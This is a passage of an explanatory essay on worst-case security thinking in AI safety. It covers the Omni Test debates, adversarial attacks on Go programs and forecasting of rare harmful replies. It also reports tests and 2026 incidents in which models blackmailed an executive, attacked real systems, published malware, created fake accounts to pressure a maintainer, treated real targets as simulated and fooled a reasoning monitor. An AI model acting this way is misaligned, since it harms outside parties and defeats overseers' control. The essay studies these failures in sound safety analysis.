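The cost of a change matters most once a system is in use. An aircraft designer can add a second sensor fairly cheaply before production, and a cryptographer can abandon a candidate in a day. Owners of existing reactors can't rebuild the containment, so the IAEA expects only reasonably practicable improvements from them. The cost of change also kept MD5 in use despite its flaws. In 2024, 20 years after Wang's first collision, researchers used MD5 collisions to forge login approvals in RADIUS, a protocol that many networks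 still relied on. Under the decision rule for fixing a flaw, a high cost can justify such a delay only while it exceeds the expected loss, which attackers can raise suddenly.

All of these rules still depend on judgement about what will happen. Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly, TEPCO that tsunamis would not exceed a certain size, and HAWK's designers that a mathematical problem was hard. Each assumption determined how the safety requirements applied, so checking a design against the requirements could not show that the assumption was wrong. So a regulator who forbids engineers to argue that a part will not fail still has to check their arguments that its failure would do little harm.

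## Does the argument apply to AI systems?

The safety argument for an AI system often includes an assumption about what the system can't do, for example that it won't find a way round a restriction or gain new abilities faster than its builders can react. If such an assumption would fail only in bizarre circumstances, the builders face the same choice as the programmer with the planets bug. Yudkowsky had AI systems in mind and used the space probe as an illustration.

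### When the product does the searching

Arbital's main example is AIXI, a theoretical design for a general AI by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI takes whatever actions it calculates will bring it the most reward, a number that arrives through a special channel. Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would control this channel and use it to train AIXI, much as people train dogs with treats. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that AIXI could get even more reward by taking the channel away from its creators. This would not be a malfunction, because AIXI is designed only to get the most reward.

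Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing data better would take up science and art, because both reveal patterns. Yudkowsky found that the AI could score much higher by setting up machines that encrypt long strings of zeros and then reveal the key. The encrypted strings look random and can't be compressed until the key is revealed, when they shrink to almost nothing.

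Both examples rely on selection, like an attacker's search for a bad input, but here the AI system that the builders made does the searching. If only one plan in a million is harmful but that plan has the highest score, the AI will choose it every time.

In Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, last revised in April 2016, Yudkowsky turns this into a standard called the Omni Test. An advanced AI should stay safe, or at least fail safely, even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If its builders can predict that it would do harm under those conditions, they should treat that as a bug.

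The Omni Test is meant to expose places where safety depends on an AI's ignorance or weakness. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any AI to become omnipotent, but builders can't be very confident about the limits of an advanced system. For example, programmers might watch an AI for sudden gains in ability and keep a pause button ready, which works only if they can react in time to every gain. To pass the test, the AI would have to detect new abilities itself and stop until the programmers approved their use. Similarly, a list of forbidden plans may miss some that a new ability makes possible, whereas a short list of permitted plans excludes them until somebody adds them.

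Yudkowsky adds a stricter rule, that an AI should never run a search that would hurt people if it succeeded, even if its builders are sure it will fail. Suppose an AI on an isolated computer keeps looking for a way onto the internet, and engineers have proved that there isn't one. The selection argument gives them no reason to worry, since a search can't find something that doesn't exist. They still have a bug under Yudkowsky's rule, because they are using computing power on a search they hope will fail.

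This is a better case for his thesis than the planets bug. One misplaced character can cause a strange crash, but an AI that keeps looking for ways around its safeguards probably does so because of its goals, which affect everything else it does. The rule needs careful reading, though, because companies ask AI models to look for security holes in software, and such a search could hurt people if somebody misused the results. Yudkowsky must mean searches whose results the AI itself would use to do harm or get past a safeguard.

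He would let engineers put the computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, as a second line of defence. He wants them to design the AI first and then add barriers, planning each as if the other will fail. The FAA similarly tells aircraft manufacturers to assume that any single component will break.

Yudkowsky accepts that a design might be unable to use unlimited power safely, but he thinks it should be able to notice that something strange has happened and shut down. An AI can only shut down in response to a new ability if it recognises the ability first, and builders can't check this by making an AI omniscient and watching what happens. Relying on the shutdown therefore also means assuming how the AI will behave in circumstances nobody has seen. This makes the Omni Test more useful for finding hidden assumptions than for certifying that a system is safe.

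### Two assumptions in one

The best-known objections are in the comments below Arbital's pages. The surviving copy doesn't show who wrote them, but the critic was almost certainly Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Another commenter on the Omni Test page calls him "Paul".

Christiano thought that Arbital's argument conflated two problems. In one, engineers tell a system to maximise X, and it does so well that they regret asking for X, as with AIXI. In the other, they train a system to pursue X but get one that pursues Y, which correlated with X during training. Christiano found it reasonable to assume that a system built to maximise something might do it very well. He thought it "considerably more speculative" to assume that whenever engineers achieve something impressive with gradient descent, they may produce a malicious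 superintelligence. Gradient descent is the standard way to train an AI model, by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it to reduce its errors. He accepted that the second problem was real, and said that most serious people would too, but he denied that anyone had shown it was like defending a computer against an attacker.

Yudkowsky replied that humans are an example of the second problem. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people have nothing like an explicit drive to do that, and need technical training even to understand the idea. He thought a powerful enough search for good behaviour would also produce systems with aims of their own. He connected this with security because an advanced system pursuing Y might pretend to pursue X. Engineers who correct every difference they notice between X and Y still don't know how many remain, just as programmers who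 fix every hole they know about can't conclude that their software is secure.

This answers only part of the objection. Human evolution shows that a search can produce creatures whose aims differ from what it selects for, but Christiano had already accepted this. The example doesn't show how often training an AI would do the same, or how often the result would be hostile. A system that hides its aims is a lot like an attacker, but the comparison matters only if training produces such a system.

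They had a similar exchange about the Omni Test. Christiano asked whether an AI made of many parts had to be safe even if one part became all-knowing and the others did not. He doubted that a large gap between the parts would open unnoticed by the AI systems designing new ones, and he thought engineers could say fairly precisely how large a gap was safe. Yudkowsky answered that the system should detect the gap, then limit the stronger part or shut down, and asked what would keep it safe otherwise. The other commenter pointed out that Christiano had only called a large gap unlikely, not safe.

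Christiano also preferred to work first on flaws that made proposals for controlling AI impractical, such as making AI systems 100 times as expensive. Other flaws looked serious mainly to someone with a security mindset, and he preferred to become stricter about those once researchers knew which approaches could work at all. He guessed that this order would also have suited the early days of cryptography. It seems sensible for research, but it doesn't justify releasing a system that still has the second kind of flaw.

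### Replies to "that is far-fetched"

In 2021 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people assume the worst for several different reasons and often confuse them. He explained how someone with each reason should respond when told that a scenario is far-fetched:

| Reason for assuming the worst | Reply |
|---|---|
| Something is optimising against you | The bad option is unusual, but something is looking for it |
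| Most of the possible outcomes are bad | It isn't far-fetched, and we should discuss how common bad outcomes are |
| You want a solution that works in every situation | It may be, but a solution to the hard case will also work in easier ones |
| You want to work where you can make the most difference | It is worse than I expect, but my work matters more if it happens |
| Many unlikely things could each cause disaster | This one probably won't happen, but we should prevent as many of them as we can |

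Shlegeris also mentions a suggestion from his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that people's plans are generally too optimistic.

For his fourth reason, Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success, p, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as researchers make progress. The benefit of a little more progress is then proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50%, but only about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%, so the same progress does about 25 times as much good at 50%. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should therefore work on scenarios worse than they expect. But someone who thinks it is nearly certain should work on scenarios better than they expect, so this reason doesn't always favour pessimism.

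For the fifth, Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and poisons it. He doesn't think this is likely, but he thinks there are probably 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 10%. The scenarios have to be credible, though, because otherwise the same calculation could be used to predict that every space probe will fail.

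In a suggestion that Shlegeris includes, Mary Phuong reduces the reasons to two questions: when should people expect things to go badly, and when should they work on the cases where they do? Only the first two rows of the table answer the first question. A researcher may study a terrible scenario because the solution would be widely useful, but that is not a reason to think the scenario will happen.

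### Whether a bad option exists, or how common it is

Shlegeris thinks people most often confuse the first two reasons, and he had done so himself until the day before he wrote the post. Suppose ten people review every action an AI proposes and would miss one harmful action in a million. That may be good enough if the AI isn't trying to deceive them. But if it is looking for an action they would miss, safety depends mainly on whether it can find one. Eliminating 99% of such actions achieves little if the AI can find one of the rest.

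Training an AI is different because gradient descent is not a targeted search for dangerous models, although some of the many models it could produce might behave well in training and attack people later. If half of the models it could produce were safe, training would have a 50% chance of producing a safe one. If only one in a billion were dangerous, people could mostly ignore the danger, because training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous model.

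So pessimists have to argue that dangerous models are common among those that training could produce, not just that one is possible. Hubinger and colleagues did this when they wrote that there are more paths to a deceptive model than to a reliably well-behaved one. Similarly, if a finished model turns out to be hostile, optimists can't defend it by saying that very few of its possible actions are disastrous.

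Both cases can arise in a single safety test. Suppose training produces 1,000 models, of which ten are hostile, and a test catches 90% of hostile models that aren't trying to hide. It will catch nine, leaving one hostile model among 991, or about 0.1%. But if the hostile models can recognise the test and behave well during it, it will catch none of them. All 1,000 models will pass, as they would if they were all safe, and 1% of them will be hostile.

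### Looking for the worst case on paper

Christiano uses exotic failures in his own research for the third of Shlegeris's reasons. As he described in 2021, he thinks of a way to train an AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the resulting AI deceives people and resists correction. If he can, he rejects the training method and looks for another, without first estimating how likely the story is.

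In one of Christiano's examples, an AI predicts what a set of cameras would show if it carried out various plans, and people rate the predicted videos. The AI then chooses the plan with the best rating. In his failure story, the AI understands the world better than the people do and finds a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and makes them show something wonderful. He thought this would probably happen eventually but was far from certain. He rejected the method anyway, because nothing he knew ruled the story out.

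Christiano does give up stories that contradict the facts. In one, the AI predicted everything by simulating the world atom by atom, including the computer it was running on. He realised this was impossible, because a computer can't run a complete simulation of itself. But the same difficulty arose when he supposed instead that the AI used a simplified model of the world that people couldn't understand.

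Christiano likes this approach because he can often think of a failure much faster than he could build and test a system. He can also work with simple cases and doesn't have to predict what future AI will look like. He put the chance of finding a method for which he could think of no failure at 25–50%, and expected most of the work to be practical even then.

This is consistent with his objections to Yudkowsky. Researchers lose very little by rejecting an idea on paper, much as HAWK's designers could withdraw it in a day because nobody was using it yet. They would lose far more by refusing to use a working system because of an equally strange scenario. The method can also be too strict. Nobody can train a model that predicts well in every conceivable world, so researchers have to choose which features of the world to be pessimistic about, and they may choose the wrong ones.

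### Is machine learning like computer security?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, doubts that the security mindset suits AI. In a 2023 reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky, he argued that machine learning is so strange that people should be wary of intuitions from any other field. For example, engineers can often swap components in an AI model without changing what it does, but swapping parts of a rocket would probably destroy it.

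Pope's main argument is that training has no opponent. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will soon switch to the other 1%, and the product will block almost none. But gradient descent won't adapt to defeat a training technique, so Pope considers one that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time very close to a full solution.

Pope accepts that users attack AI models with carefully chosen prompts, but points out that the models aren't looking for such prompts. He also doesn't think a good AI has to resist every possible input. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make any human behave badly, but decent people try to avoid being tortured. Similarly, he thinks it would be far easier to build an AI that avoids corrupting inputs than one that no input could corrupt. He adds that the security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children, who are the best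 example we have of how a general intelligence acquires values.

Pope is right that training doesn't adapt to the engineers' defences, and Shlegeris makes the same point. Pope's comparison with rockets is less convincing. It shows that AI models tolerate many changes that nobody chose for their effect, but security specialists worry about things designed to cause a failure, like a video file built to crash FFmpeg.

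Whether a 99% success rate is nearly good enough depends on how often people use the technique and what happens when it fails. If developers used it to train 100 powerful AI systems and the results were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one had bad values. One failure might be tolerable if the other 99 systems could contain it. Pope agrees that a sufficiently bad failure would create a hostile intelligence. He and Yudkowsky both want to avoid that, but they disagree about how hard it is to avoid.

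*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, is further from the Omni Test. It defines alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" rather than love of humanity, ranks detection above prevention, and maintains that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. The essay deliberately omits caveats, so its claims are stronger than those its author might make elsewhere. Yudkowsky puts prevention first because he doubts that people could stop a hostile superintelligence once it existed. If the essay is right about survival, a rare failure in training would be more like a word processor crash, which people can recover from, than the loss of a probe.

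### Should believers have to show an exploit?

Some critics of AI safety research would rather see a demonstration than another argument. *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, a post by the pseudonymous writer lc, takes its title from a rude slogan among security researchers meaning "proof of concept or get out". ("Wordcelism" is slang for relying on clever words.) Researchers who follow the rule credit someone with finding a flaw only after that person has made an attack work, at least on a toy program.

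The post explains why arguments alone are unreliable. People remember a warning that came true and forget the ones that didn't, so people benefit from predicting as many disasters as possible. Security researchers also earn more when people are worried. And it is easy to invent an attack that convinces an ordinary programmer but fails because of a detail the defenders had thought of. lc compares this to inexperienced chess players who weaken their position by defending against threats that aren't there.

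lc illustrates the rule with an imaginary conversation in the 1980s. Someone who has heard about memory errors at a party warns the programmer of fingerd, a small network program. In the first version, the two discuss the danger without understanding it and agree on a defence against an attack that wouldn't have worked. In the second, the programmer demands a demonstration. The partygoer spends eight weeks making one, discovers that the real attack is different and worse, and they choose a defence that would stop it.

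But lc admits that the internet still goes down in the second version, because an attacker finds a way round the new defence. lc says the main mistake in the first conversation was adding defences instead of changing the programming language or compiler to make memory errors impossible. That change could have been made without a demonstration. The example therefore shows that working attacks help people understand a flaw, but not that people should wait for a working attack before fixing it.

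Security teams also sometimes fix flaws before anyone has demonstrated an attack. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has announced security fixes for crashes that showed signs of memory corruption. It had no working attack, but said it presumed that with enough effort someone could exploit at least some of the bugs. The usual answer is that Mozilla had good reason to presume this, because attackers had exploited thousands of similar errors before. AI safety researchers have no comparable record of AI systems turning against people.

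Cryptographers have acted on even less experience. In 2006 they held a conference on defences against quantum computers, when the standard demonstration of a quantum attack was factoring 15 into 3 × 5. But they had a mathematical proof that a large enough quantum computer could break the codes in use. The arguments that training will produce hostile AI are much less certain.

Demanding a demonstration is fairest when somebody claims that a system has a particular flaw. It makes less sense as a defence of somebody who claims to be 99.99999% sure that a system has no serious flaws, since that person also needs evidence. Nobody would want a full demonstration of a hostile superintelligence, either. A reader who made this point in a later review of lc's post suggested a milder rule, that people without a proof of concept should admit they are unsure. The reader also thought a growing emphasis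 on experiments had improved the field.

Since 2023, lc's demand for a working attack has become easier to meet for ordinary software, because AI models such as Mythos Preview can write attacks as well as find flaws. For AI systems, researchers can build small models with the suspected flaw, but they then have to show that larger models would behave the same way.

### Agents inside a predictor

Perhaps the strangest theoretical flaw in the AI literature affects a predictor that nobody can build. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, described an ideal way to predict a sequence of data, such as the ones and zeros from a camera. It considers every computer program that would have produced the data so far, and gives each one a weight of:

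2^(−length of the program in bits)

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple explanations count for more. To predict the next bit, the method compares the total weight of the programs that would output 1 next with the total for those that would output 0. For example, after 0101010101, "keep repeating 01" outweighs "repeat 01 five times, then output only ones" because it is shorter. These starting weights are the *Solomonoff prior*, and AIXI uses a version of them to predict the results of its actions.

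Christiano argued in 2016 that some of these programs could contain agents who would manipulate the predictions. A short program can simulate a whole universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in it. They might work out that people somewhere else were using Solomonoff's method to make important decisions, and that a program simulating their universe was one of its hypotheses. They could then arrange some easily located part of their universe to match the data those people had seen. When a crucial decision came, they would change the pattern to get the result they wanted.

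Such a program would compete with an honest one that simulates our universe and reads the data from the real camera. Suppose the honest program needs 400 bits to describe the laws of physics and 200 to pick out the camera. The manipulators' program also needs 400 bits for its laws, plus 50 to say where in their universe to read the data. It may need only 100 more to pick out this camera, because the manipulators ignore places where nothing important depends on a prediction. Their program would then be 50 bits shorter than the honest one and have about 10^15 times its weight, so the predictor would mostly use its predictions. But if picking out the camera took 200 bits instead of 100, their program would be 50 bits longer than the honest one, which would then have about 10^15 times the weight. All these figures are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones.

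The manipulators could fool the predictor only a limited number of times. The weights of all the programs add up to at most 1 at the start, and the honest program has a weight of 2^(−600). Whenever the predictor gives the correct next bit less than an even chance, more than half of the remaining weight belongs to programs that were wrong, and the predictor discards them. The honest program always remains, so the total weight can't fall below 2^(−600), and this can happen at most 600 times. But the manipulators could choose when to cause these errors, and a single error at the right moment might be enough.

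This is a design error by the standard of the Omni Test, whichever program is shorter. The predictor would use its computing power to run agents who want to deceive its users, and it would be unsafe precisely because that power was unlimited. The argument also contradicts the belief, which engineers might easily hold, that a perfect predictor must be harmless because it only makes predictions.

People who think the flaw is irrelevant point out that no computer can run Solomonoff's method, since it has to consider every possible program. The method also has no penalty for running time, even for a program that simulates a universe for billions of years, whereas a real predictor has to answer in a reasonable time. An engineer who wanted to approximate the method could halve a program's weight each time its running time doubled. A program that ran for 2^300 steps would then have its weight divided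 by 2^300, and quick approximations would usually outweigh any program that simulated a universe from the beginning, including the honest one.

This penalty is a reasonable design fix for anyone approximating Solomonoff's method, and finding it didn't require an estimate of how likely the manipulators were. The dispute is harder to settle for neural networks trained by gradient descent. They don't work by listing programs, and no existing network could simulate a universe with intelligent life in it. They might share a more general weakness, because training that rewards a model only for matching data can't distinguish an honest model from one that matches the data until it has a reason to stop. But Solomonoff's method is certain to include any manipulator that a program can describe, because it includes every program. Gradient descent produces one model at a time, and we can't estimate from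 the argument about simulated universes how often that model would be dishonest.

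## What have tests and incidents shown about rare failures in AI systems?

Engineers can't use arguments about simulated universes to estimate how often a trained AI model will misbehave. Researchers have looked for better evidence by patching a strange weakness in Go-playing programs, forecasting rare behaviour in language models and inventing scenarios designed to elicit misconduct. In 2026, AI models attacked real computer systems during security tests, which let researchers compare their expectations with what happened.

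### Patching a Go program

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against that year's version. But the second program was a weak player overall, and amateurs could defeat it, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

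The attacker won by a method called the cyclic attack. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save the stones. Humans can easily see the danger, and one of Wang's co-authors learned to carry out the attack by hand and beat several superhuman programs. The attacker could still win when KataGo had more time to search, even at 10 million visits to possible positions before each move.

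Opponents who are trying to play well seldom build such rings, so KataGo could be superhuman on average and still have this flaw. The attacker found it by searching for anything that made KataGo lose.

KataGo's developer responded by changing its training. From December 2022, about one in 1,250 of the games KataGo played against itself in training began from a hand-written position based on the attack. The developer later raised this to a few in every 1,000. The patched KataGo never lost to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against it. They also tried their own defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then trained an attacker to beat the new KataGo.

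| Defence | New attack | KataGo's search (visits per move) | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring with many stones close to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |

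KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits per move, so it was playing at full strength in all of these games. In the first attack listed, KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating a position stopped it from recapturing. The attackers also needed little computing power. The one that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of what had gone into KataGo.

As a third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, in case the old type was bad at recognising rings. The new program also lost to cyclic attacks. They now suspect the training method, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never play an opponent that exposes its mistakes.

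These results support Yudkowsky's view that a strange failure can reveal a wrong algorithm. A person who understands one ring can deal with the others, but KataGo seems to have learned only the versions it was trained on. With the patches, attackers won less often, and beating the program from the nine rounds took more computing power when it searched further. That may be good enough for a game. The win rates are for programs from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how today's KataGo would do.

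### Forecasting what a small test will miss

Suppose a language model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply to any query. A developer who tries 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of seeing no harmful replies, and would need to try about 3 million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. People send language models billions of queries a day, and at one billion a day this model would give about 1,000 harmful replies daily.

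In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures before anyone sees them. A model can answer the same query in different ways, so one that refuses a request almost every time may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*, and they can estimate it by asking repeatedly or calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each word. Developers can therefore measure how close a model came to failing a test it passed.

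The developer first converts each query's elicitation probability, p, into a score that rises with p:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that people also use to predict record floods, suggests a simple pattern for the highest scores. If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores:

log S = aψ + b

The developer finds a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To make a forecast for n queries, the developer extends the line to the score that only one query in n should exceed and then converts that score back into a probability.

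If this pattern holds, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | About 1 in 3 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably see no harmful replies, but could work out the last three rows from the first two.

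Jones and colleagues tested their method on four Claude models, using requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve. If both figures for their method cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Underestimates give developers false confidence. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

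A developer can use a forecast this rough as a warning of failure, but not to support a claim of ultra-high dependability. The forecast also assumes that the public's queries resemble those in the test. An attacker who learns from each refusal would break that assumption, as would a situation that nobody thought to include.

Later forecasts have drawn on how people use the models. In September 2026, OpenAI published forecasts of misaligned behaviour based on simulations of its staff using Codex, its coding agent. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. At that rate, a model would reason this way in about 7,600 of every million tasks.

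### Scenarios designed to provoke misconduct

Some behaviour appears only in unusual circumstances, so researchers also create those circumstances in tests. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described tests of 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, a model handling a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to protect itself, and the company knew of no such case in real use.

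In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared this kind of research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. By that standard, the 96% rate shows that a model can resort to blackmail when a story pushes it that way, but does not measure how often it would do so in real use.

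An artificial scenario can also make a model look better than it is. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was being tested, the model used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it classified the situation as real and 6.5% of those where it classified the situation as a test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has used less dramatic scenarios. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that such tests have to establish whether a model will misbehave, which is harder than finding out what it can do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of four leading models sabotaging safety research.

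In later tests, UK AISI gave models work in which sabotage was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI warned that the tests covered few kinds of misconduct and that models were getting better at recognising tests.

### Tests that reached the internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents from its own security tests. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

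In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of Python code. Fifteen outside systems installed the software before the library removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that check new software. One of them leaked its login details, and the model used these to enter the company's database.

In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into a stranger's system and stopped after recognising a company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but the command for giving up didn't work. The model then broke into somebody else's computer.

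Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), attributed the incidents mainly to operational mistakes. Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation, so it seemed to have attacked real systems because it had been misinformed. Anthropic changed its diagnosis after further experiments.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without the rest of the story. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, whereas the original had said so for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the model said the internet might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the test about as often, in roughly 45% of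 replays.

Telling Mythos 5 bluntly that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Reminding it which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in ways that let it finish the task, and that it was willing to risk harm to do so. Closing the internet connection would therefore have patched this one failure without fixing its cause. The programmer with the planets bug has to work out whether a crash comes from one bad line or a general mistake, and here the experiments pointed to a general mistake.

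### AISI's own test

In July 2026, AISI had its own incident, which involved no configuration mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and had turned off their usual security safeguards to measure what they could do. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

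According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, AISI counted 19 actions outside the intended limits in 10 of 122 runs across all the models. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI replayed the incident with simulated tools and added up to 16 statements to the model's notes saying or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually agreed, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 statements, it still continued the attack in every replay. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 replays.

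Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the same incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

Both organisations also built new simulated tests based on the incidents. AISI wrote 100 scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity:

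| Model | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 has the worst results in both columns. The two newer models look nearly safe in one column and worrying in the other, partly because the testers counted different things. Anthropic also used an automated examiner that tried to draw out bad behaviour, and it warns that its rates are probably too high as a result. These percentages are better for comparing models within one test than for predicting how often any model will misbehave in practice.

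### Could the premise have been designed out?

Anthropic's safety argument relied on the tests having no internet access. The company believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. UK AISI could also have isolated its test. It no longer gives models internet access by default, and it now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

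But isolation can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Isolation also doesn't help with ordinary work that requires the internet, so developers still need models that stop when they should.

Some simpler changes would have helped. Anthropic could have specified which systems were in scope, which none of its instructions did. It could also have provided a working way to abandon the task. When the company replayed the research model's test with that option, the model gave up every time within four steps of finding that its target had disappeared.

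A second layer of protection might have failed for the same reason as the first. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, and it flagged about 1% of what Mythos 5 did. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The monitor had treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. Like the three flight computers in Taipei, the two layers weren't independent, because one false statement could defeat both.

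Anthropic also had a possible fix before it released Mythos 5. It trained one version on some tasks that were impossible to complete properly and rewarded the model for accepting that they were. It worried that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees preferred a version trained without them. That version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released it, and now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake. This is clearer in hindsight, because the test results at the time gave only weak grounds for rejecting the more usable version.

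### Had the artificial tests predicted it?

Anthropic's earlier tests had hinted at such failures. They had found Claude Fable 5 making excuses for price-fixing and Mythos Preview searching for login details it hadn't been given. In about one in 4,000 training episodes, Mythos 5 had also excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website was simulated. The website really was simulated in those episodes, so these were harmless failures in Felten's sense, but the same excuse became dangerous once a model was on the real internet.

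But Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of anything this severe. It had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. AISI's earlier tests had mostly looked for sabotage of safety research, whereas Mythos 5 went too far in pursuing its assigned task. Time was another problem. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use.

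Summerfield and colleagues were therefore right to doubt that artificial scenarios could show how models would behave elsewhere. But the incidents make it harder to dismiss misconduct in a test on the grounds that the scenario was artificial, since these models used the same kind of reasoning in the real world. Critics who want a working demonstration now have one of recklessness but not of hidden aims, because Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing anything except the assigned task.

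Anthropic has added scenarios like these to its tests. Training models only to pass them could have the same result as training KataGo on known positions. Anthropic's broader training on impossible tasks is closer to a design fix. In one experiment, it reduced biased reasoning but did not eliminate it, lowering the average score from 4.1 to 2.8 on a scale of 1 to 10.

### How rare were these failures?

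After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. But most of the 481 million transcripts had nothing to do with attacking computers. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. Six of those runs were part of an incident, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one in five runs.

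All three rates are correct for the runs they cover. Predicting how often such failures will happen would require knowing how often models will face an impossible task with an open connection and no clear limits, which nobody has measured.

Companies also choose which incidents to disclose, and can disclose only the ones they find. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI warned that the six additional cases of misconduct it published didn't show how often its models misbehave.

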